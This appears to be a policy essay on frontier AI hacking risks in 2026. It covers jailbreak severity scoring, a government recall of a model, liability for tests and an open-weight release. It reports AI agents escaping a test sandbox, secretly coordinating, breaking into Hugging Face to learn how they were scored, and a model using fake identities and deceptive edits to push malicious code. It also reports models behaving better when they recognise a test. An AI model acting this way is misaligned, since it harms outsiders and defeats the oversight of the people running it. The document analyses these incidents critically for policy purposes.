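The government and Anthropic had no agreed way to rate how bad a jailbreak was. Software makers have long had one for vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores them from 0 to 10. Anthropic proposed a similar system for jailbreaks, as Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* explains. The company worked on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published a draft in early July. The table shows the draft's four factors and how they might apply to the jailbreak that Amazon reported.

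| Factor | What it measures | Amazon's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | None, according to Anthropic's comparison tests |
| Breadth | How many different targets and kinds of attack it works on | Probably low: several flaws, but only routine work |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill someone needs to turn it into an attack | Unclear: one demonstration, but no attack |
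| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the technique | Probably high, since the questions resembled those of ordinary defenders |

The scorer adds up the four results to get a level from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers may not lower the level, but they may raise it, for example if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has exposed a dangerous flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, meaning it is only worth noting. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's jailbreak belongs at level 0.

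The result depends almost entirely on the first factor, the capability gain. If an official had thought the gain was small but not zero, the other three factors would have counted, and the high score for discoverability might have raised the level. The developer usually knows the most about the capability gain and has the strongest reason to call it zero, so an outside tester such as CAISI should score that factor, or at least repeat the comparison with weaker models.

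Capability gain also changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a tool that many programs use to record their activity. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell before anyone else could, the jailbreak would have scored high. Today the same jailbreak would score zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding how urgently to fix one jailbreak, but the score measures only marginal risk, so it can't show whether the tools that everyone already has are too dangerous.

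A shared score would still have helped in June. The two sides could at least have identified their disagreement, which was probably about how much more an attacker could have got from the same method. Officials would also have found it harder to justify a recall over something they had scored at level 0 or 1.

Other firms took up the idea slowly. In November, five months after the order, the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). The industry had moved from one company's draft to a joint proposal, but the proposal is not yet a standard that governments must consult before recalling a model.

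### Whether the recall was fair

A government should be able to stop a dangerous release, and Anthropic agrees. In its statement on 12 June, it asked only that the government use this power through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. The government also had some reason to worry, because the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was the most capable in the world at hacking, and researchers had got past some of those safeguards within two days of the release. If officials honestly believed that attackers could soon do the same on a large scale, a short pause while experts checked would have been sensible.

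But the government showed Anthropic very little evidence. The letter gave no details of the threat, and Anthropic said that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Nolan mentions a report that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. That would have been a much stronger reason to act, but the report did not say what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said that the White House had never raised it. Even when a government can't publish such information, it can share it in confidence with the company's security staff, who need the details to fix the problem.

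Ninety minutes' notice would be reasonable if an attack were under way, because a government may then have to act first and explain afterwards. But it should explain quickly. Fable 5's customers waited until 30 June. Even when the first clearance came, it was still unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government, according to Wingrove and Metz.

The order was also a poor match for the danger. It would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while cutting off a British hospital. It covered Mythos 5 too, although Amazon's jailbreak bypassed safeguards that Mythos 5 did not have, and Mythos 5's users had already passed Anthropic's checks. The government could instead have told Anthropic to send all requests involving software flaws to Opus 4.8 until CAISI had finished testing, which would have dealt with the reported problem without disrupting everyone else's work.

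Anthropic could have offered the same thing without waiting for an order. By Friday evening it had seen a demonstration of the technique, and its system for switching users to Opus 4.8 was already running. Even if Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was minor, a few days of extra blocking would have done it far less harm than the suspension did. If Sacks's account is accurate and Anthropic refused to make any change, it showed poor judgement, though not the "recklessness" that the official alleged.

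The way the government acted may also make later releases less safe. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that AI firms might become less open with the government about their models. A firm that has seen a competitor lose its best product over a minor jailbreak has a reason to search less hard for jailbreaks in its own models, or to keep quiet about those it finds. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* quotes Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, on "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The order came only days after an executive order of 2 June set out the administration's approach to testing new models. Within two weeks, at the administration's request, OpenAI had limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners.

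The recall also hurt defenders, though probably less than the headlines suggested. About 200 organisations had access to a Mythos model through Glasswing. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so organisations that still had Mythos Preview, which was nearly as good as Mythos 5, could presumably go back to it. Partners outside the United States were worse off than American ones, because on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating their return to Mythos 5. Defenders who relied on Fable 5 lost a good programming tool, but its classifiers had already blocked much of their security work.

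The settlement may hinder defenders more in the long run than the suspension did. Security professionals had complained about Fable 5's classifiers before the order, and CyberScoop expected the new one to make defensive work even harder. In the invented example of a million requests, blocking 6% of legitimate requests instead of 5% would stop another 9,990 of them. Anthropic accepted more blocking of legitimate requests to stop a technique that, according to its own evidence, gave attackers nothing they could not already get from weaker models.

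## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face during an OpenAI test

Ten days after Fable 5 went back on sale, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. An agent is a copy of a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI was running these agents to test how well its models could hack. Neither OpenAI nor any customer had told them to attack Hugging Face. Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

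### What the agents did

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known flaw and has to produce a working exploit. OpenAI ran it without the classifiers that screen customers' requests, because the classifiers would have hidden how much the models could do. It also tried to keep the agents off the internet. Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198.

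OpenAI meant to keep the agents from communicating with each other. In METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study the risks of advanced AI, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to do so anyway and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, using login credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they gained administrator-level access to part of Hugging Face's network and downloaded four private collections of code.

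OpenAI describes the attack as cheating, with agents looking for the answers to their tasks. METR thinks the agents mostly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test. They already knew how to produce correct answers but expected the scoring system to check their methods, though OpenAI had never set up such a check. METR also found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group.

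METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators could not run the research model, but they had about 1,300 records of what agents did and wrote. These records are good evidence about the attack, though not about the weeks before it.

The known harm was modest. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company replaced credentials, brought in forensic specialists and reported the break-in to the police. Many developers download models and data from Hugging Face, so an intruder with different aims might have done much more damage.

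### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the break-in. In late May one of its teams noticed agents using the internet without permission during training. On 27 June a security alert led staff to ExploitGym, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of an internal system. Staff took the system offline, made repairs and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day.

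KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that the intruder was its own agents until 20 July. It announced the finding on 21 July, and by 25 July it had stopped training and running the research model.

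OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July is the hardest to defend, because by then it knew that agents had taken over one of its systems. The company accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says that the leaders in charge of incidents did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other. This is a weak excuse for the mistake, because someone at the company had seen those messages in May.

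OpenAI also had better precautions available. It found afterwards that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the test. A second model that reviews risky actions for customers would have flagged many of the dangerous steps. A firm may have to turn off a classifier that blocks hacking to measure hacking ability, but it can leave on a monitor that steps in only when an agent tries to attack somebody else's computers.

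### Claude Mythos 5 and the software maintainer

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made a different mistake in the same month. It gave seven models a practice network to break into. Its *Incident Report* explains that it deliberately left the models connected to the internet with the developers' hacking classifiers off. The institute wanted to see what the models could do with the tools a human attacker would have.

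In 10 of 122 runs, agents took actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project, then created fake identities to press the maintainer into accepting it. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only people's vigilance had prevented it.

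AISI accepted much of the responsibility. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, it had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran, and it had been slow to reconsider internet access as models improved. A faulty prompt had also led agents in some runs to believe they could not finish the task within its limits. But Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders in runs where it had all the instructions it needed, so the prompt only partly explains the attacks.

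In October AISI and Anthropic published separate studies of the model's behaviour. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the attack in a simulation with no internet connection (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They added facts to the model's notes showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when they asked it directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. When they let it continue the task, it attacked in every trial, even after 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

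Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", using bad arguments to reach the conclusion that let it continue. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many real projects have. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where the models themselves had said attacking would harm real people, though Mythos 5 gave bad justifications most often. A firm therefore can't establish that an agent is safe by asking it to assess an attack.

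Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the test had an open internet connection and lacked safeguards, but Anthropic did not blame the test alone. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes the company calling the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they had become better at recognising tests. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that recognising tests explains part of the improvement in Claude Opus 5.5. If so, the model may behave worse when it doesn't suspect it is being tested.

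AISI was mainly responsible for exposing the maintainer to the attack, since it opened the connection and didn't monitor it. Anthropic was responsible for training a model that would deceive a stranger to finish an exercise. Anthropic has also reported four incidents in its own tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems, one of them as early as January 2026. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says of such cases, "You just don't test without monitoring."

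### A duty that begins before release

Keeping a model from the public protects people from criminals who would misuse it, but not from the model itself while the firm trains and tests it. OpenAI had withheld its research model as completely as a firm can, yet the model did more direct damage to an outside company than most released models have. A firm's duty to outsiders therefore has to begin when a model first becomes able to hurt them. Anthropic met part of that duty by deciding not to sell Mythos Preview, but it still had to contain the model while its staff and partners used it.

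The spies who misused Claude in 2025 bore most of the blame for their intrusions, but the break-in at Hugging Face had no human attacker to bear it instead of OpenAI. An AI agent's decision is not a human act, so it does not break the chain of causation on Hart and Honoré's account. OpenAI trained the models, chose the tasks, removed the safeguards and supplied the computers. Others, such as the people who left credentials exposed, made the attack easier, but none of them had set thousands of agents to work on hacking.

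OpenAI only had to foresee the general kind of harm, even if it could reasonably say that nobody predicted an attack by 700 cooperating agents. By its own account, developers have known for years that models find unintended ways to score well, and OpenAI had published research on this a decade earlier. In April, Anthropic had also reported that an early version of Mythos Preview escaped from an isolated computer. OpenAI's discoveries in May and June alone were enough to show that its agents could leave the test.

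The duty should also cover internal use outside tests. Adding safeguards during development only when a model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold may be too late, because a model needs containment as soon as it can break into an ordinary company's network.

### Imposing risk on people who did not agree to it

In "Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance" (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to approving a risk whenever its total expected benefits exceed its total expected harms, because this can justify exposing one person to danger entirely for the sake of others. By this reasoning, the two tests were not acceptable just because Hugging Face and the maintainer suffered fairly little.

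Hansson instead starts from the idea that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Taken literally, this right would forbid nearly everything, since even a careful driver puts pedestrians at some risk. Requiring consent would not help, because any one pedestrian could then stop all traffic. Hansson argues that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, I may drive past your house because you may also drive past mine and we both benefit from having cars.

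Tests of hacking ability do not have this give-and-take. Hugging Face could not run agents that might break into OpenAI, and the open-source maintainer had no agents at all. OpenAI would reply, with some truth, that everyone gains from testing because a firm that knows what its model can do will build better safeguards. But everyone would gain just as much from a test with better monitoring. The extra risk came from how OpenAI ran the test, which mainly saved OpenAI time and trouble.

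A testing programme could meet Hansson's standard if the firm reduced the risk to outsiders as far as it could without ruining the test, told them promptly when something went wrong, and paid for the damage. The firm should also share what it learns, for instance by reporting any flaws its agents find. OpenAI reported such flaws to the maker of the internal software that its agents had attacked. Outsiders would still face a small risk they had not agreed to, but in return they would get safer models and a promise of compensation.

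### Strict liability

Under strict liability, someone must pay for damage they cause even if they took every precaution. The classic English case is *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner had a reservoir built above old mine workings he did not know about, and the water burst through and flooded a neighbour's mine. He had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords made him pay because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

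American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a widely used statement of the law, counts an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Testing frontier models for hacking meets the first condition, since very few organisations do it. The second is harder to satisfy, because the intruders copied data and injured nobody. An escaped agent that shut down a hospital would come much closer to meeting it.

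Reasonable care might also remove most of the danger. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical had leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because more careful handling would have prevented the leak and ordinary negligence law was enough to encourage that care. Similarly, the Hugging Face attack probably would not have happened if OpenAI had heeded its warnings, so a victim may not need strict liability to win.

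The rule would matter more if a firm had done everything right and an agent got out through a flaw that nobody knew about. Making the firm bear the loss would not mean blaming it, but it is fairer than leaving the loss with the victim, because the firm chose to run the test and will profit from the model.

### Whether liability would discourage testing

The most serious objection to making firms pay for every accident is that it may discourage testing, which is itself a duty. A firm that doesn't test for hacking ability can't know what safeguards its model needs. If tests expose it to lawsuits, it may run fewer or easier ones and unknowingly release a more dangerous model.

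Suppose a test has a 1% chance of doing $50 million of damage to outsiders, and that spending $200,000 on containment would reduce the chance to 0.1%. The expected damage would fall from $500,000 to $50,000, so a firm that didn't spend the money would be careless under an ordinary negligence rule. Under strict liability, even a careful firm would be responsible for the remaining $50,000 in expected damage. That is a small addition to the cost of building a frontier model and is unlikely to stop a test that the firm needs. If the remaining risk were much larger, the firm should reconsider running the test in that form.

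Strict liability for tests could still do harm if firms faced weaker rules after release, because a firm might then prefer not to know what its model could do. The law should require firms to run the tests as well as pay for accidents, so that they can't save money by skipping the tests. A public body like AISI differs slightly because it tests for everyone's benefit and earns nothing from the models. But the risk to the maintainer was just as high, and the fairest arrangement would be for taxpayers to cover any damage.

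Some officials went further. Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced a letter from 15 states in August. According to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the states told OpenAI to stop the testing activities that had led to the hack until it met certain conditions. Pausing these tests is sensible while OpenAI makes repairs. But if OpenAI kept building more capable models during a long ban on tests, everyone would know less about those models, so a firm that can't test a model safely should also stop developing it.

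Firms can often test models without exposing outsiders. In September, UK AISI studied whether GPT-6 Astra would attack people outside its task. Another AI system simulated the internet, so nobody was at risk. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that Astra made such attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. However, a model may notice the simulation, and Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of part of their October study for that reason. More realistic tests will therefore sometimes be necessary, but they can use copies of real services or a few outside organisations that have agreed to take part.

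### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it kept such tests under strict control. He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

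OpenAI's report confirms some of the facts, including the alerts in June and July. The dispute is more about what OpenAI should have concluded from those alerts and whether its public statements were misleading. The figure of 80 could matter a good deal to whether the statements were misleading, but it is hard to assess without knowing how serious the other incidents were.

California Attorney General Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, a claim against someone who interferes with rights that the whole community shares. The public nuisance claim is close to Hansson's concern. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), Bonta's office said that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's unsafe experiments.

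Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices and remove the danger to the public. He also asks for restitution, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court could reach a far larger sum by counting the people OpenAI misled, but the orders about testing would probably still protect outsiders more.

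OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the state was singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, and said the company would keep working with Bonta's office. OpenAI is right that others have had similar failures, and it disclosed a lot about this one. But a whole industry can be careless, as the tugboat owners without radios were, and the other labs' failures don't explain why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July.

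California's lawsuit against OpenAI was a week old on 23 November 2026, and no court had decided whether the company broke the law. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), published that day, mentions no ruling.

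## Moonshot's open-weight release of Kimi K3.1 Pro

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI could switch off the research model that had done most of the damage. A developer that has published a model's weights can't switch it off, because the copies on other people's computers keep working. The Chinese company Moonshot AI gave up that control when it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in autumn 2026, but first tried to make the model worse at hacking.

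Moonshot announced the model on 24 October. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Customers could use it immediately through Moonshot's service. The company promised to release the weights by 4 November and did so on or around that date. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that they were on Hugging Face.

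### What Moonshot removed

During post-training, Moonshot saw the model get steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security exercises among the practice tasks. For the open version, Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026).

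Maier concludes that nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. That may be true of the general training data, but somebody must have chosen to include the security exercises. Moonshot could easily drop those exercises, but it could not remove the model's understanding of how programs work, which an attacker also needs, without ruining the product.

Moonshot measured the filter's effect with its own test of exploit writing. The model gets the source code and a compiled copy of a program such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model has three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing, with the program's usual defences switched on. Moonshot also tested a similar version trained without the filter. The scores in the table come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

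| Model | Tasks solved | Number solved if the test had 21 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the filter | 90.5% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% | 18 |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |

The last column is an inference. The smallest test that could produce all four percentages has 21 tasks, though a test with 42 or 63 would also fit. If Moonshot used 21, the model solved two fewer tasks with the filter, and a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

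Even taken at face value, the reduction is modest. The released model fails on 19% of tasks, compared with 9.5% for the unfiltered one, but it still solves more than twice as many as K3. Without the filter, the extra training would have raised K3's score by 57 percentage points, and the filter removed about a sixth of that gain. K3 came out in July, so Moonshot's models were gaining about 19 points a month, and the filter set them back by roughly two weeks. The last few points on a test are usually the hardest to gain, so the real setback may have been closer to a month.

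An attacker can also try again. A model that solves 81% of tasks within three attempts would succeed on about 43% of individual attempts and solve 89% of tasks within four, if every task were equally hard and each attempt independent. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so a fourth attempt would help less. Still, the filter probably makes attacks a little more expensive and prevents few of them.

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, because few developers do so and the results make its own precaution look weak. Other firms could copy the method and remove more.

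### Outside tests and retraining

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its own results on 8 December in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI used three new simulated networks to compare Kimi with Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use. It called Kimi the first open-weight model to reach a comparable level.

*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither broke into the hardest network, although GPT-6 Astra and its successor had. One extra success in ten attempts is no evidence that Kimi is better. Although the networks had no staff defending them, the tests show how much hacking ability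 the filter left in place.

They also show how fast Moonshot caught up. In July, a joint British and American study gave K3 an overall score of 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in one simulated attack, while the leading American models reached step 28.5.

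AISI tested only the released model, so its results can't show how much better the unfiltered version would have done. No one appears to have published a test of a copy retrained to hack, so it is unknown whether users have restored the lost ability. The nearest evidence comes from biology. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) reports that small models trained without texts relevant to biological weapons stayed largely ignorant of the subject even after retraining on 300 million tokens of such texts.

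Moonshot's filter is probably easier to undo than that of O'Brien and colleagues, who filtered their data from the start. K3.1 Pro began as K3, which could already solve a third of the exploit tasks. Material for retraining is also easier to find. Thousands of old flaws are public, many with working exploits, and a computer can check whether a new exploit works. A skilled group could therefore rebuild the exercises that Moonshot removed. Most criminals couldn't afford to retrain such a large model, but a state could.

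### Care that has to come before release

A firm that hosts its model can add safeguards and ban users after release. Anthropic added a new classifier in response to Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5, and it banned the spies who misused Claude in 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing the weights permanently removes these options. Before release, the developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often train it to stop refusing.

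A firm that publishes weights owes the public at least as much care as a firm that hosts its model, but it has to take nearly all of that care before release. It has to consider what people might do with the model over many years, including retraining it and connecting it to better tools. Testing only the model it is about to upload is not enough, because people can make it more dangerous later. The firm should also pay a team to retrain a copy for hacking, and base its decision on what that copy can do.

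Irreversibility is also a reason to wait, even when releasing at once looks worthwhile. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed this in "Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility" (1974), using the example of building on wild land. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being fairly safe, so that open release does 10 units of good, and a 10% chance of being dangerous, so that release does 60 units of harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60, or 3 units. Suppose the firm instead spends three months finding out which kind of model it has, which reduces the value by 1 unit, and releases the model only if it is safe. The expected value is then 0.9 × 10 − 1, or 8 units.

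The example optimistically assumes that the firm will learn the truth by waiting. Customers of a hosted model know that the firm may be watching, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what attackers will do in private. But the firm can learn a lot from outside testers. Moonshot published the weights within two weeks of announcing the model, and AISI's results came about five weeks later. If Moonshot had waited for a test like AISI's, it would have known before publishing the weights that the model was as good at hacking as one that Anthropic kept from the public.

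Delaying a release helps only if someone uses the time well. In August, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's researchers still found the published model's safeguards easy to get past. Zhipu would have done more for the public by spending those weeks scanning widely used software and reporting the flaws to maintainers, because retraining the model can't undo a patch.

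Moonshot no longer controls the model, but it can still do some of that work by running the same searches as an attacker, reporting what it finds and paying for repairs. It should also tell users how to contain the model. Constantin reports that K3 escaped from a test environment in August and went online to look for the answers, so anyone who runs its successor as an agent may face the problem that OpenAI failed to manage in July.

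### The marginal-risk argument

Moonshot justified the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was less capable than closed models (those whose developers keep the weights) that had been public for at least three months. If attackers already had something better, one more model would add little to the danger. Moonshot could also say that DeepSeek would publish an equally capable model anyway, an argument any firm can make about its rivals.

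The best closed models are the wrong baseline for this argument, because attackers can't use them freely. In OpenAI's August test, for example, normal safeguards blocked nearly all of the advanced hacking tasks that approved customers could complete, so a criminal with an ordinary account could use very little of the models' advanced hacking ability. The argument would be sound with the right baseline, because a firm isn't to blame for harm that would have happened without it, and a rule that ignored the tools already available would forbid even harmless releases.

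Other open-weight models are a better baseline. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash did slightly better than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, which suggests that the release added almost nothing. But AISI found that no earlier open-weight model had matched Mythos 5, which suggests that the release added something. Both could be right, because Moonshot tested single exploits and AISI tested whole break-ins, which also require a model to explore a network and keep track of a long plan. The release probably added little risk from exploit writing and more from complete attacks.

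Price also matters, because a cheaper model of equal ability lets the same criminal attack many more victims. A comparison of the best scores leaves this out. In July AISI looked at tasks that both Claude Opus 4.5 and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro always solved. Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28, so for $1,000 an attacker could complete 80 tasks with Opus and more than 3,500 with DeepSeek. Martin reports that each of Kimi's successful attacks cost AISI about $42, but AISI gave no figure for Mythos 5, so it is unclear how much cheaper Kimi was.

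Running a private copy costs more than these prices suggest. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Holding them in memory would take 18 data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. So a small-time criminal will probably pay a company that hosts the model, and that company could monitor its customers much as Anthropic does. The host therefore takes on part of the duty that Moonshot gave up. But there may be many such hosts, and an attacker needs only one that doesn't monitor its customers.

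Groups that run K3.1 Pro on their own computers can use it in complete privacy. If the spies who misused Claude in 2025 had done this, no AI firm would have seen their requests, closed their accounts or warned the victims. This lack of oversight is the largest risk that open release adds, and it would remain even if the open model were no better than a closed one.

Kimi refused none of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers didn't have to jailbreak or alter it. The filter was the only precaution that affected them. Safeguards therefore make less difference in this case than critics normally imply when they object that users can strip them from open-weight models.

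Moonshot's rule also sets no limit on how dangerous a released model can be. It lets a firm publish the weights of any model that trails the public closed models by three months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects that some time in 2027 open-weight models will match the best closed models of December 2026. Moonshot's rule would allow a firm to publish such a model as long as a better one was already on sale.

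Closed developers also defend their releases by comparing them with other models. In June Anthropic defended Fable 5 partly by showing that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the flaws that Amazon's researchers had found. In October Moonshot defended K3.1 Pro by pointing to better closed models. Each argument may be fair by itself, but when each side measures its releases against the other's, the baseline keeps rising and no firm ever has to consider whether the total danger has become too great.

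A fixed limit would avoid this. For example, a firm could promise not to publish the weights of any model that, after retraining, can break into a realistic network with active defenders. K3.1 Pro might well fall within this limit, since nobody has shown that it can break into such a network. The firm would also know in advance when to stop, which it can't learn from Moonshot's rule.

### The case for openness

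Open weights have large benefits, some of which bear directly on hacking. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate the July break-in with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, the safeguards blocked much of the work, so they switched to an open model from Z.ai. Classifiers strict enough to stop attackers had also obstructed the victims, who had little time to wait for a firm to approve an application.

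Open models could help most with neglected software. Moonshot argues that they let more organisations examine their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. Restricted programmes give priority to software that millions of people use. With an open model, the people who maintain a hospital's 20-year-old booking system could check it without needing anyone's approval or sending its code, and any flaws in it, to a foreign company.

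The owners still have to get the flaws fixed, and attackers who obtain a copy of the program can scan it too. An open model therefore mainly helps owners of neglected software who also get money or skilled help, and it may leave the others worse off.

Independence from suppliers has been a stronger argument for open weights since the US government's order in June cut off Fable 5's customers. Pierre Stock, a vice president at the French developer Mistral, told Nolan that regulated businesses such as banks and hospitals mostly ask for continuity, and that nobody can cut off access to a model once its weights are public. The developer also cannot withdraw an old version that a customer's systems rely on.

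Stock also warned that Chinese models might become subject to export controls, and Beijing has drafted controls that cover AI hacking tools. These could deny users the next version of a model but wouldn't disable the copies they already have. A hospital that depends on an open model is therefore safe from a sudden shutdown, though its model could become outdated.

The other traditional argument is that outsiders can inspect an open model. Researchers can study its internal workings and test it without the developer's permission, and AISI says that some of its own safety research needs access to weights. But nobody can read billions of numerical weights the way they can read a program's source code. Stock raised the possibility that someone could adjust a model to leak a company's secrets, and an inspector might not find the change. Outsiders also cannot confirm from the weights which data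 Moonshot removed. They would need the training data, or the unfiltered version for comparison, and publishing that version would defeat the purpose of the filter.

Open weights also limit the power of firms that restrict access to their models. A defender whom OpenAI's identity check wrongly rejects has no real way to appeal, but can download Kimi or rent it from a host. That alternative gives the closed firms a reason to treat defenders better.

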